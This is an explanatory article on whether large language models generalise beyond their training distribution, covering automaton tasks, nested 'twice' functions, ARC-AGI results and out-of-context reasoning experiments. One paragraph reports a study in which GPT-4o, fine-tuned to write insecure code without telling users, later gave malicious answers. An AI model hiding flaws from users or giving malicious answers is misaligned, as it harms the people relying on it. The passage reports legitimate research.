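# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models: do they apply concepts to cases they have rarely seen?

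## What does it mean for a case to be new and still follow from a concept?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give right answers on cases unlike those it learned from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can often state a rule correctly and apply it to ordinary examples. The question is whether they also get the right answer when the same rule determines it for an example that hardly anyone has written down.

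What counts as unusual depends on what the model learned from, so the training comes first.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The same model can therefore score an existing text or produce a new one, a token at a time. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous collection of text. They minimise the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text from the collection and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. The result is a base model, whose distribution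 p̂ approximates p, the distribution the texts came from.

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their training data. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released all the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then a shorter stage on long documents.

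*Post-training* comes next. The Olmo 3 "thinking" models were first trained to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of the text in the first stage.

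The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of all the texts and tasks in these stages. Ettinger and colleagues chose their proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and fitting a formula to predict which mixture would work best. The chosen mixture greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software among web pages, and favoured Python over Java among programming languages. The team also repeated good pages and dropped bad ones. In one example they give, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. How common something is in the world, or even on the web, is therefore only a rough guide to how common it was in training.

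*In-context learning* means picking up a task after training, from instructions or examples in the prompt. As de Wynter (2025) stresses in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, the weights stay frozen, so the model has to work out the task from the prompt and what the weights already hold. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much those steps can matter. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3, which answered at once, said 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length first, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably arrived at 1. The question is hard partly because such models receive the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than in letters, and spelling it out gets around this. More generally,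 a model can build on each step it writes, and this may break a strange problem into familiar ones.

### Three ways to be outside the training distribution

Researchers use "out of distribution" for several different situations, and it pays to keep them apart.

Some cases have zero probability of appearing in training. To study them, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a miniature language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in aabb. The language has two rules, that the numbers match and that no a follows a b. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on such strings, then gave it openings like abaa, which break the rule about order and so could never occur in training. The model could still follow the rule about numbers by finishing with as many b's as a's. It did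 so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, given helpful or misleading extra data, did equally well on ordinary strings but scored very differently on the impossible ones.

A string that never occurs in the training data adds nothing to the average loss that training minimises, so the loss doesn't determine how the model behaves on that string. That behaviour comes from the *inductive biases* of the learning method, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

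It is hard to be sure that a real language model never saw a given case in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) makes this point and, for its cleanest experiment, uses a model trained from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4. Those stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelt word is new to that model.

A prompt with a tiny probability is a more realistic case, and the average error constrains the model's answer to it almost as little. Suppose that a kind of prompt turns up once in a trillion texts, and that the model gives the right continuation a probability of one in a million when it should be nearly certain. This adds 10⁻¹² × ln(10⁶), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, to the average error, which is negligible beside the errors on more common text. Two models can therefore look equally good by the usual measure and give completely different answers to rare prompts. Reizinger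 and colleagues prove a result of this sort for in-context learning. They take an idealised text distribution from which a perfect predictor would learn tasks given in the prompt, and construct another distribution, arbitrarily close to it, that gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough. A low average error is thus no evidence that a trained model handles rare prompts correctly, though the result doesn't show that trained models get them wrong.

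A case can also be new because it combines common parts in a new way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes such cases from those with new parts. In one of its training examples, each letter of APPL moves thirteen places along the alphabet to give NCCY, and then the first letter moves to the end to give CCYN. The paper calls the test string PALP "compositional" because it has the same letters in a new order. It reserves "out of distribution" for strings like APPY, which contains a letter that was missing from the training strings.

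Taken literally, though, new combinations are everywhere. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and Olmo 3 trained on fewer than 10¹³ tokens, so nearly every sum of two such numbers is new to it. Nobody would call adding them exotic. The newness of a particular string means very little; the useful notion of an out-of-distribution case is a case of a *kind* that was absent from the training data or extremely rare in it. That leaves some room for judgement about where one kind ends and another begins. (It also matters which data one has in mind. De Wynter calls a test item out of distribution when it differs from the examples in the prompt, whatever the model may have met in training.)

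### Why "interpolation" is a poor guide

According to an older view, neural networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. If the examples lie at 2 and 9 on a number line, 5 is interpolation and 12 is extrapolation. With more dimensions, the usual definition relies on the *convex hull*, the region enclosed by a skin stretched tightly around all the training points. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation.

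In high dimensions, a new point almost always falls outside the convex hull of the points already seen. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 10¹³ points for 100 dimensions and a 148-digit number for 1,000. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the intuition that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary, so even a new sample from the same source tends to fall outside the hull.

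The same happens with real data. A trained image network represents each photograph internally as 512 numbers, and Balestriero and colleagues kept a few of these at random. When they kept ten, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but when they kept thirty, 1% did. Image networks still recognise new photographs well, so by this definition most of their successes are extrapolation.

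Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test samples do lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Even there, measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Whether test samples lie inside the hull therefore depends on the space in which one measures, and in neither study does being inside it separate right answers from wrong ones.

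*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still uses the convex hull of the training distribution to define what a language model can reliably do, and calls the model a "statistical interpolator". It doesn't specify the space in which to draw the hull, but gives token embeddings and feature representations as examples. Unless being inside the hull predicts accuracy in the chosen space, this boundary would class many ordinary successes as beyond what the model can reliably do.

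### Answers that follow and answers one must look up

A better distinction is between questions whose answers can be worked out by reasoning and questions whose answers cannot. Quite possibly nobody has ever written down the sum 4,817,236,905 + 7,340,118,226, but the rules of addition fix the answer at 12,157,355,131. A private person's date of birth also has one right answer, but if no document records it, no amount of reasoning can recover it.

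The sum is a *derivable case*, meaning that its right answer follows from a definition or rule, whether or not anyone has seen the case before. Kalai and Vempala make the same distinction between "systematic" facts, such as 572 < 120523, and "arbitrary" ones, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They prove a lower limit on error for arbitrary facts. The limit applies to calibrated models, which are roughly those that give statements probabilities matching how often they turn up in real text. Under some further assumptions, such a model must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Statisticians have long used the number of facts seen once to estimate how many remain unseen. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of birthdays. If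 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear just once, a pretrained model should be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Post-training can teach the model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, which is the best it can do without looking the date up.

This limit does not apply to systematic facts. Kalai and Vempala see "no statistical reason" for a model to get them wrong. Errors on derivable cases are therefore interesting, because the model had, or could have had, all the information it needed.

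An answer can be derivable and still be hard to find. The rules of a cipher determine what an encrypted message says, but there may be no feasible way to compute it, as Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK is also derivable, but the way the word was split into chunks made them harder to count. A fair test therefore needs short derivations and inputs that the model can read.

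### Functions that take functions

Higher-order functions meet both conditions. An ordinary function takes a value and returns a value. For example, `add3` adds 3, so `add3(10)` is 13. A *higher-order function* takes a function as an argument or returns one. The most familiar is `map`, which applies a function to every item of a list, so `map(add3, [1, 5, 8])` gives `[4, 8, 11]`. Programmers use `map` very often, and models train on a lot of code, which made up about a fifth of the midtraining data for Olmo 3.

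Another higher-order function, `twice`, has a definition of one line:

`twice(f)(x) = f(f(x))`

Given a function, `twice` returns a new function that applies the old one two times. So `twice(add3)` adds 3 and then adds 3 again, and `twice(add3)(10)` is 16. Since `twice` accepts any function whose output can serve as its own next input, it also accepts itself. To work out `twice(twice)(add3)(10)`:

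1. Put `twice` in the place of f and `add3` in the place of x. The definition turns `twice(twice)(add3)` into `twice(twice(add3))`.
2. The inner part, `twice(add3)`, adds 6.
3. The outer `twice` applies that function two times, which adds 12.
4. Starting from 10, the answer is 22.

Someone who notices only that the line contains "twice", "add3" and "10" might well say 16. The definition, followed to the letter, gives 22.

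There is a general law behind this. *Lecture 2 — Simple calculations with the Church λ-calculus*, a course text on a minimal formal language in which everything is a function, represents the number n by the function that applies f n times. In that scheme `twice` is the number 2, and applying the number n to the number m yields m to the power n. Applying `twice` to itself therefore gives 2², or four applications. The counts then grow very fast, and the position of the brackets matters:

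| Expression | Applications of `add3` | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `twice(add3)(10)` | 2 | 16 |
| `twice(twice)(add3)(10)` | 4 | 22 |
| `twice(twice(twice(add3)))(10)` | 8 | 34 |
| `twice(twice)(twice)(add3)(10)` | 16 | 58 |
| `twice(twice)(twice)(twice)(add3)(10)` | 65,536 | 196,618 |

The same text states the Church–Rosser theorem, which implies that an expression in this language has at most one final form, and so at most one correct answer, whatever order one simplifies it in.

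Function application is an unusually clean test of whether a model can apply a concept to rare cases. The whole definition fits in the prompt, so a wrong answer cannot come from a missing fact, and a few lines of code can check the result. The same rule also covers both common and very rare cases. Code and textbooks often apply functions to lists, and expressions like `twice(add3)` are common in teaching material, but each further layer of nesting should be much rarer than the one before.

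Nesting is an imperfect measure of novelty because more deeply nested expressions usually take more steps. A model that fails on the last row of the table may have interpreted the expression correctly but made a mistake in the steps. A familiar expression that needs the same arithmetic can serve as a control, such as `add3(add3(add3(add3(10))))`, which also equals 22. If a model can state the definition of `twice` and evaluates both the control and `twice(add3)(10)` correctly, but gets `twice(twice)(add3)(10)` wrong, the additions did not cause the error.

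## How can we tell that a case was absent from training?

Each further layer of `twice` should be rarer in the training data than the one before, but for the leading models this is a guess, because their training data is secret and runs to trillions of tokens. Researchers therefore have to argue that a case is absent, and none of their several ways of doing so is conclusive for these models.

### Counting what the data holds

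The obvious method is to search the model's training data, which is possible when the developers have released it, as with Olmo 3. Anyone with enough computing power can then count how often `twice(twice)` and `twice(add3)` occur and compare the two. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) studied such counts and found that a term's frequency in the training data affected in-context learning, as Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) note in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*.

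Counting how often a case appears in the training data gives the most direct evidence available, but a search counts strings, while what matters is whether the *kind* of case is rare. A search for `twice(twice)` misses the same function when it is named `applyTwice`, written in λ-calculus notation or described in plain English. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that the kind is absent, and it is weak evidence about a model trained on different data.

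When the training data is secret, researchers estimate its contents from public data. The number of public code repositories in a programming language roughly indicates how much of that language was in a model's training data, and tests in obscure languages, such as EsoLang-Bench, rely on this kind of evidence. Developers filter the data, repeat parts of it and add synthetic text, so a twofold difference between two languages in public repositories may not carry over to the training data, though a thousandfold difference probably does.

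### Choosing the data oneself

Researchers who train their own model know exactly what it has seen. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) trained small transformers of two to eight layers on program synthesis, the task of writing a program that fits given examples. Their programs were formulas in one variable, x, with up to six operations drawn from the four of arithmetic, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. They listed every such formula, then removed duplicates and formulas with too few valid outputs, which left about 7 million. They trained each model on a million formulas. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that reproduced them all.

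With a complete list, Voigt and colleagues could place every formula on two maps. One map puts formulas close together if their code has a similar structure, and the other if their graphs have a similar shape. On each map, they drew a boundary around the centre that enclosed 80% of the formulas. They trained only on formulas inside the boundary, then tested on unseen formulas from inside and outside it.

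The model was no less accurate on graphs of a new shape, getting 13.1% right at the first attempt both inside and outside the training region. Its accuracy did fall on formulas with a new structure, from 18.8% inside the region to 13.0% outside. Some of that fall may be because formulas with unusual structure are harder to write, even for a model trained on them. Testing a model trained on both regions would show how much harder they are.

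Another of their experiments has roughly this kind of control. Every kind of case could appear in training, and only the frequencies differed. A model trained on a sample spread evenly over the shapes of graphs scored 30.5% on new formulas chosen the same way, but only about 10% on two test sets chosen by other rules. A model trained on a more mixed sample scored about 19% on all three test sets. The three sets were about equally hard for that model, so the first model's drop from 30.5% to about 10% probably comes from the frequencies in its training data. Apparently, a kind of case can be present in the data but so rare that the model does much worse on it.

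Voigt and colleagues could be certain that a case was absent from training, but their models were very different from the systems people use. They were tiny, knew only arithmetic and wrote no chain of thought. Larger models did better, but accuracy grew only with the logarithm of computing power, and the gap for new structures didn't close.

### Measuring the gap

There are two usual ways to express such a loss. The *absolute gap* is the accuracy on default cases minus the accuracy on variant cases. The *relative gap* is

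(ID − OOD) / ID,

where ID is the accuracy on in-distribution cases and OOD the accuracy on out-of-distribution ones. For the new structures above, the absolute gap is 18.8 − 13.0 = 5.8 percentage points. The relative gap is 5.8 / 18.8, or about 31%, so the model lost nearly a third of its successes.

The absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. When Voigt and colleagues gave the model ten attempts at each formula instead of one, it solved 41.6% inside the boundary and 30.5% outside. The absolute gap nearly doubled, to 11.1 points, while the relative gap shrank to 27%. Reporting only one gap can make the extra attempts look harmful or helpful, so a study should give both raw scores.

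Neither measure corrects for guessing. On yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, a model that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy is doing no better than chance, yet its relative gap is only 44%.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers usually treat the default version of a task as ID and a variant of it as OOD. Counterfactual task suites create these variants by changing one rule of a familiar task. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base ten but 63 in base eight. Success in base ten shows that the model can add, and only the base changes between the two versions. Researchers assume that the variant is rarer in the training data, which is usually safe.

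A wrong answer to the variant might only mean that the model missed the instruction. A comprehension check, such as asking which number follows 7 in base eight, tests for this. If the model answers 8, its wrong sum doesn't show whether it can add in base eight. If it answers 10 but then gives 61 for the sum, it has applied the changed rule in a simple case and failed to apply it in a slightly harder one. Only this second failure is evidence about whether models apply the concepts they have.

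### Drawing tasks at random

People who invent variants tend to start from tasks they know, as do people who write on the web, so an invented variant may already be in the training data. Gupta and colleagues therefore generated their tasks at random, using *deterministic finite automata*, imaginary machines with a fixed number of states. An automaton reads a string one letter at a time, and its only memory is its current state. A table lists which state each letter leads to from each state. Some states are accepting, and a string belongs to the automaton's language if the machine ends in one of them.

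Suppose the three states stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2 on division by 3, the letters a, b and c add 0, 1 and 2, and only remainder 0 is accepting. When the machine reads `bca`, it goes from 0 to 1, then back to 0, and stays there, so the string is in the language. Another b takes the machine to 1, so `bcab` is not in the language.

Gupta and colleagues used machines with three states and three letters. For each machine they chose the starting state at random, then a random next state for every combination of state and letter, and tossed a coin for whether each state was accepting. They threw out machines whose states all gave the same verdict and machines with states that no string could reach. Each machine then yielded two kinds of question:

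- **Completion.** The model sees 30 ten-letter strings from the language and a new opening of five letters. It must add one to five letters so that the whole string belongs to the language.
- **Next mark.** The model sees 30 letters with a 1 or a 0 after each, according to whether the string up to that point belongs to the language. The last mark is missing, and the model must supply it.

The study compares the models with simple programs. An *n-gram* predictor looks only at the last few symbols. To predict the missing mark, a 4-gram finds earlier occurrences of the last three symbols and gives whatever usually came next. It cannot track the hidden state. A brute-force search tries every possible three-state machine, keeps those that fit the examples, and takes a vote among them.

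The researchers tested 25 language models, from open models with 7 billion weights up to GPT-5. The basic prompt presented the strings without explaining where they came from. Most models only answered directly. Five proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5, were also tested with a prompt that asked them to think step by step. For these five, the main results use the better of the two scores. The last row of the table gives GPT-5's best score when the prompt explained where the strings came from.

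| Predictor | Completion (% right) | Next mark (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random completion, or always the same mark | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, with the source explained | 87.5 | 96.7 |

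Every model lost to the 4-gram on both tasks. The guessing row matters here, because GPT-5's 83.6% looks respectable until one notices that always giving the same mark scores 68.9%. Of the 27.5 points between that and the brute-force search, GPT-5 gained 14.7 and the 6-gram 24.6. (GPT-5 faced only 30 machines, so its scores are uncertain by several points.)

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. The results with a fuller prompt point to a narrower conclusion.

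When the prompt explained that a hidden three-state machine had produced the marks, GPT-5 matched the brute-force search. It could apply the idea of a finite automaton but didn't infer it from the marks alone. The explanation helped less on the completion task, where GPT-5 stayed slightly below the 4-gram model. The basic questions are not quite derivable cases either, since nothing in them rules out a more complicated source.

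Gupta and colleagues closely examined the remainder machine described above. Division by 3 is a common concept, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned sums or remainders in 1,000 answers, even with a prompt that described the hidden states as rooms in a house. It got 93.5% right where the last symbols determine the answer and 43.8% where they don't, compared with 97.3% and 60.7% for the 6-gram. A common concept in an unfamiliar notation can evidently be as hard to spot as a rare one.

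Random sampling removes the bias towards well-known tasks, but it doesn't prove that a case was absent from training. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there are only 78,786 three-state machines of this type, few enough that training data might cover many of them. With ten states there would be about 3 × 10²⁷, far more than any collection of text could describe. Even that would only prove that a particular machine was new, since finite automata in general are standard material in computer science courses.

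### Puzzles written to be new

People can also write tasks that are meant to be unlike any earlier ones, and keep them secret. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules draw only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

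ARC-AGI-2, from early 2025, kept the format and made the rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. All three versions are meant to be easy for people. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but that doesn't show that most people could. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of the original puzzles in which crowd workers averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the public evaluation set.

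AI systems have since caught up. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1%, as the news site The Decoder reported. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, listed by late November 2026:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
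| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The lower rows show that a model can solve nine in ten of the older puzzles and almost none of the games, which is a reason not to read too much into the puzzle scores.

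Keeping a test private helps keep its exact puzzles out of training, but models may still train on similar ones. While checking Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. They infer that ARC data was well represented in its training, and that models can "overfit" even a private test if the public puzzles are similar enough. They could not say how much this raised scores. The winning team in their 2025 contest made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, so by then some systems had clearly trained on puzzles of this kind.

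Some ARC puzzles can be solved without any earlier training. A system called CompressARC starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

The ARC-AGI-3 games should be harder to prepare for, since ARC Prize keeps a set of them hidden. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that tests guesses about a game and saves the confirmed rules to files. It scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games.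 Both systems worked out rules during play, but outsiders can't check whether the companies had also trained their models on similar games.

### What else can produce a gap

A variant may be harder in itself. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, gave models tasks based on a series of machines with increasingly powerful memory, from finite automata to general computers. Accuracy fell as the machines grew more powerful. If a changed rule makes a model keep track of more things at once, the model may do worse even if the rule is familiar.

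Length is a related problem, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Comparing the case with a familiar control that has the same number of steps addresses this, as with the chain of `add3` calls used as the control for `twice(twice)`.

The way text is split into tokens can also affect a model's accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues put commas between the letters of their strings to force uniform tokens, accuracy on completion fell, even though the rule was the same and only the tokens differed. Voigt and colleagues avoided this issue by feeding numbers into their models directly instead of as text.

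A poor explanation can look like a failure to generalise, as GPT-5's jump from 83.6% to 96.7% on the missing marks suggests. The software around the model can have the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled, with the same weights, when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that carries its reasoning from move to move, and 70.3% with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

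How answers are marked also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues left out answers they couldn't parse, so a model with 25 right answers, one wrong and four unreadable scores 96%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would give 83%. If a strange format produces more unreadable answers, this choice alone can hide or create a gap in scores.

### Is "outside the distribution" just a name for failure?

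Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, holds that language models do well only inside their training distribution. In an online debate about this claim in March 2026, one experienced programmer objected that it may be empty. Models can clearly combine features that appeared separately in training but never together. If "inside the distribution" covers everything one can make by recombining existing texts, however abstractly, it is hard to name anything outside it. People can still conclude after a failure that the case must have been outside the distribution, but this explains nothing unless they could have predicted the failure.

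The same programmer offered the rival explanation that models mostly fail because they lack context about what the user wants. Some of the evidence above fits this. GPT-5 solved the missing-mark task once the prompt explained the source, and GPT-6.2 Astra did far better at games when it could keep its own reasoning.

The objection holds for loose uses of the phrase. The ARC-AGI-3 games were supposedly just as new in September 2026 as in March, yet the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9%. Knowing only that a task is new evidently doesn't help much in predicting how well models will do on it. Any prediction has to be about a particular model and its training data.

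To meet the objection, researchers would have to fix their measure of novelty in advance, calculate it from the training data or a proxy without looking at the model's answers, and use it to predict which cases the model will fail. The comparison cases would need the same number of steps, equally readable tokens and equally full explanations, and novelty would have to predict errors better than difficulty or missing context does. The most convincing evidence would come from adding examples of the rare kind to the training data and finding that those errors disappear while errors on equally hard cases of other kinds remain.

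Voigt and colleagues' distance measurements partly answer this question. When they tested models on formulas unlike those in the training sample, the formulas the models solved were closer, on average, to their nearest training formula than the ones the models failed to solve. Distance depends only on the data, so in principle it could predict failures. But we can't tell from a difference in averages how well distance predicts any single failure, and the difference almost vanished when the model trained on the mixed sample was tested on formulas chosen the same way.

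Nested functions would allow a sharper test. Someone could count the forms of `twice` in Olmo 3's public data, under all the names and notations they can think of, and publish a ranking of expressions by how likely the model is to get them wrong before running it. Each expression would be paired with its `add3` control. If errors followed the counts even when the number of steps was equal, rarity would explain errors that difficulty doesn't. The training distribution wouldn't be needed as an explanation if errors followed the number of steps alone.

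## Where do models apply what they learned to new domains?

A right answer is evidence of generalisation only if the model could not have copied it. One way to rule out copying is to invent a name, train the model further to link that name to a fact, and then ask kinds of questions that the extra training did not include.

### Learning a function from its outputs

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. This means they further trained the finished models on a small set of new examples. The experiment on functions used only GPT-3.5 and gave each of 19 simple functions a random six-letter name such as `rkadzu`. The functions included x + 14, x − 11, 3x + 2 and ⌊x/3⌋ (division by 3, rounded down). Each basic training example was a short Python file that applied one function to a whole number between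 −99 and 98, and the model had to supply the result. If `rkadzu` stood for ⌊x/3⌋, `rkadzu(19)` should give 6.

No training example asked what any function was. After training, the researchers asked the model to write each function's definition in Python, without a chain of thought or any input-output pairs in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* reports that the model could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones of the form ax + b.

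As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model answered "x + 14" when asked about the *other* functions, since it might sometimes give that answer whatever the question. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions but ignored the function's name would score 1 in 19 on this baseline, or about 5%.

The fine-tuned model could also invert functions, working out x from the result, although its fine-tuning examples only went from x to the result. Earlier research found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided this problem with functions because it had already learned to invert them in pretraining.

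The model did much worse at composing functions, even though the researchers added training examples for eight of the functions that composed them, added or subtracted two of them, or added a number to one. On the remaining functions, the model beat the baseline by 20% on addition and subtraction but by only 6% on composition. So it could often define a function but wasn't much good at passing that function's output to another one. A chain of thought would probably have helped a lot, since the model could have written down f(x) before applying g.

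Functions like x + 14 are common, and the web may contain many examples of their inputs and outputs. To test rarer functions, the researchers fine-tuned a model on additions and subtractions with random constants of up to 1,000. The model did well even on x + 883.

They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. The model infers something from many separate training examples and later uses it when none of them is in the prompt. Another of their experiments used places instead of functions. The models learned the distances from "City 50337", which stood for Paris, to well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Other made-up names stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. On average, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about typical food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

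The same models did worse when asked for distances of less than 2,000 kilometres. A model that had identified City 50337 as Paris should have been able to estimate its distance from Brussels, since GPT-3.5 presumably knew roughly how far apart the two cities are. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in the fine-tuning data. If so, a model could identify the city and still get its distance from a nearby city wrong.

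Removing the functions' names made the task even harder. The training examples came from two functions out of a set of five, with nothing to indicate which function produced each example or that there were two. The models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at identifying the two functions from a list, though better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

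### A new name for an old concept?

In an online discussion of these results, one reader found them unsurprising because fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to a concept the model already had. GPT-4 can answer questions about x − 176 when someone types that expression into the prompt, so, the reader argued, something inside the network must already represent the function. On this account, each fine-tuning step slightly strengthens the link between the new name and this representation, until the model can define and invert the function using skills it already had.

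Later work supports part of this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many of the published examples, fine-tuning had roughly the effect of adding the same list of numbers to the network's internal activity whatever the prompt, which pushed the model towards a general concept. When the researchers trained only such a list and left the rest of the model unchanged, they got the same kind of generalisation.

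This mechanism may also help explain a harmful example. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. If the easiest way to fit the new examples is to strengthen a general tendency, the effects will also appear in cases very different from those examples.

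The objection is probably right about much of the mechanism, but that mechanism still requires the model to apply a concept across several tasks, some of which never appeared together with the new name. To do all of this with a new name, the network needs a representation of "subtract 176" that it can use to calculate, to invert the function and to write Python.

The simplest form of the objection also wrongly predicts that a model that calculates a function correctly will define it correctly, because the name would lead to a single ready-made concept. One of the researchers compared each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with its success at defining the same function, and the correlation was only about 0.16. One model was 82% accurate on 1.75x for such inputs, yet its definitions included 3.5x, 2x and 1.5x. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models can state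 a rule but fail to apply it. The model's ability to calculate the function was at least partly separate from its ability to describe it.

### One feature in several languages

Interpretability researchers look for shared concepts inside the network by identifying *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that go with a recognisable idea. They then change a feature to see how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The model supplied the word for "big" in each language. Many of the same features were active in all three cases, including some for smallness and some for the idea of an opposite, while other features tracked which language was in use.

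The researchers then changed one set of features at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym", the model produced another word for "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it produced the word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These effects show that the model used the features to produce its answer, which observing their activity alone would not have shown. The same research found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

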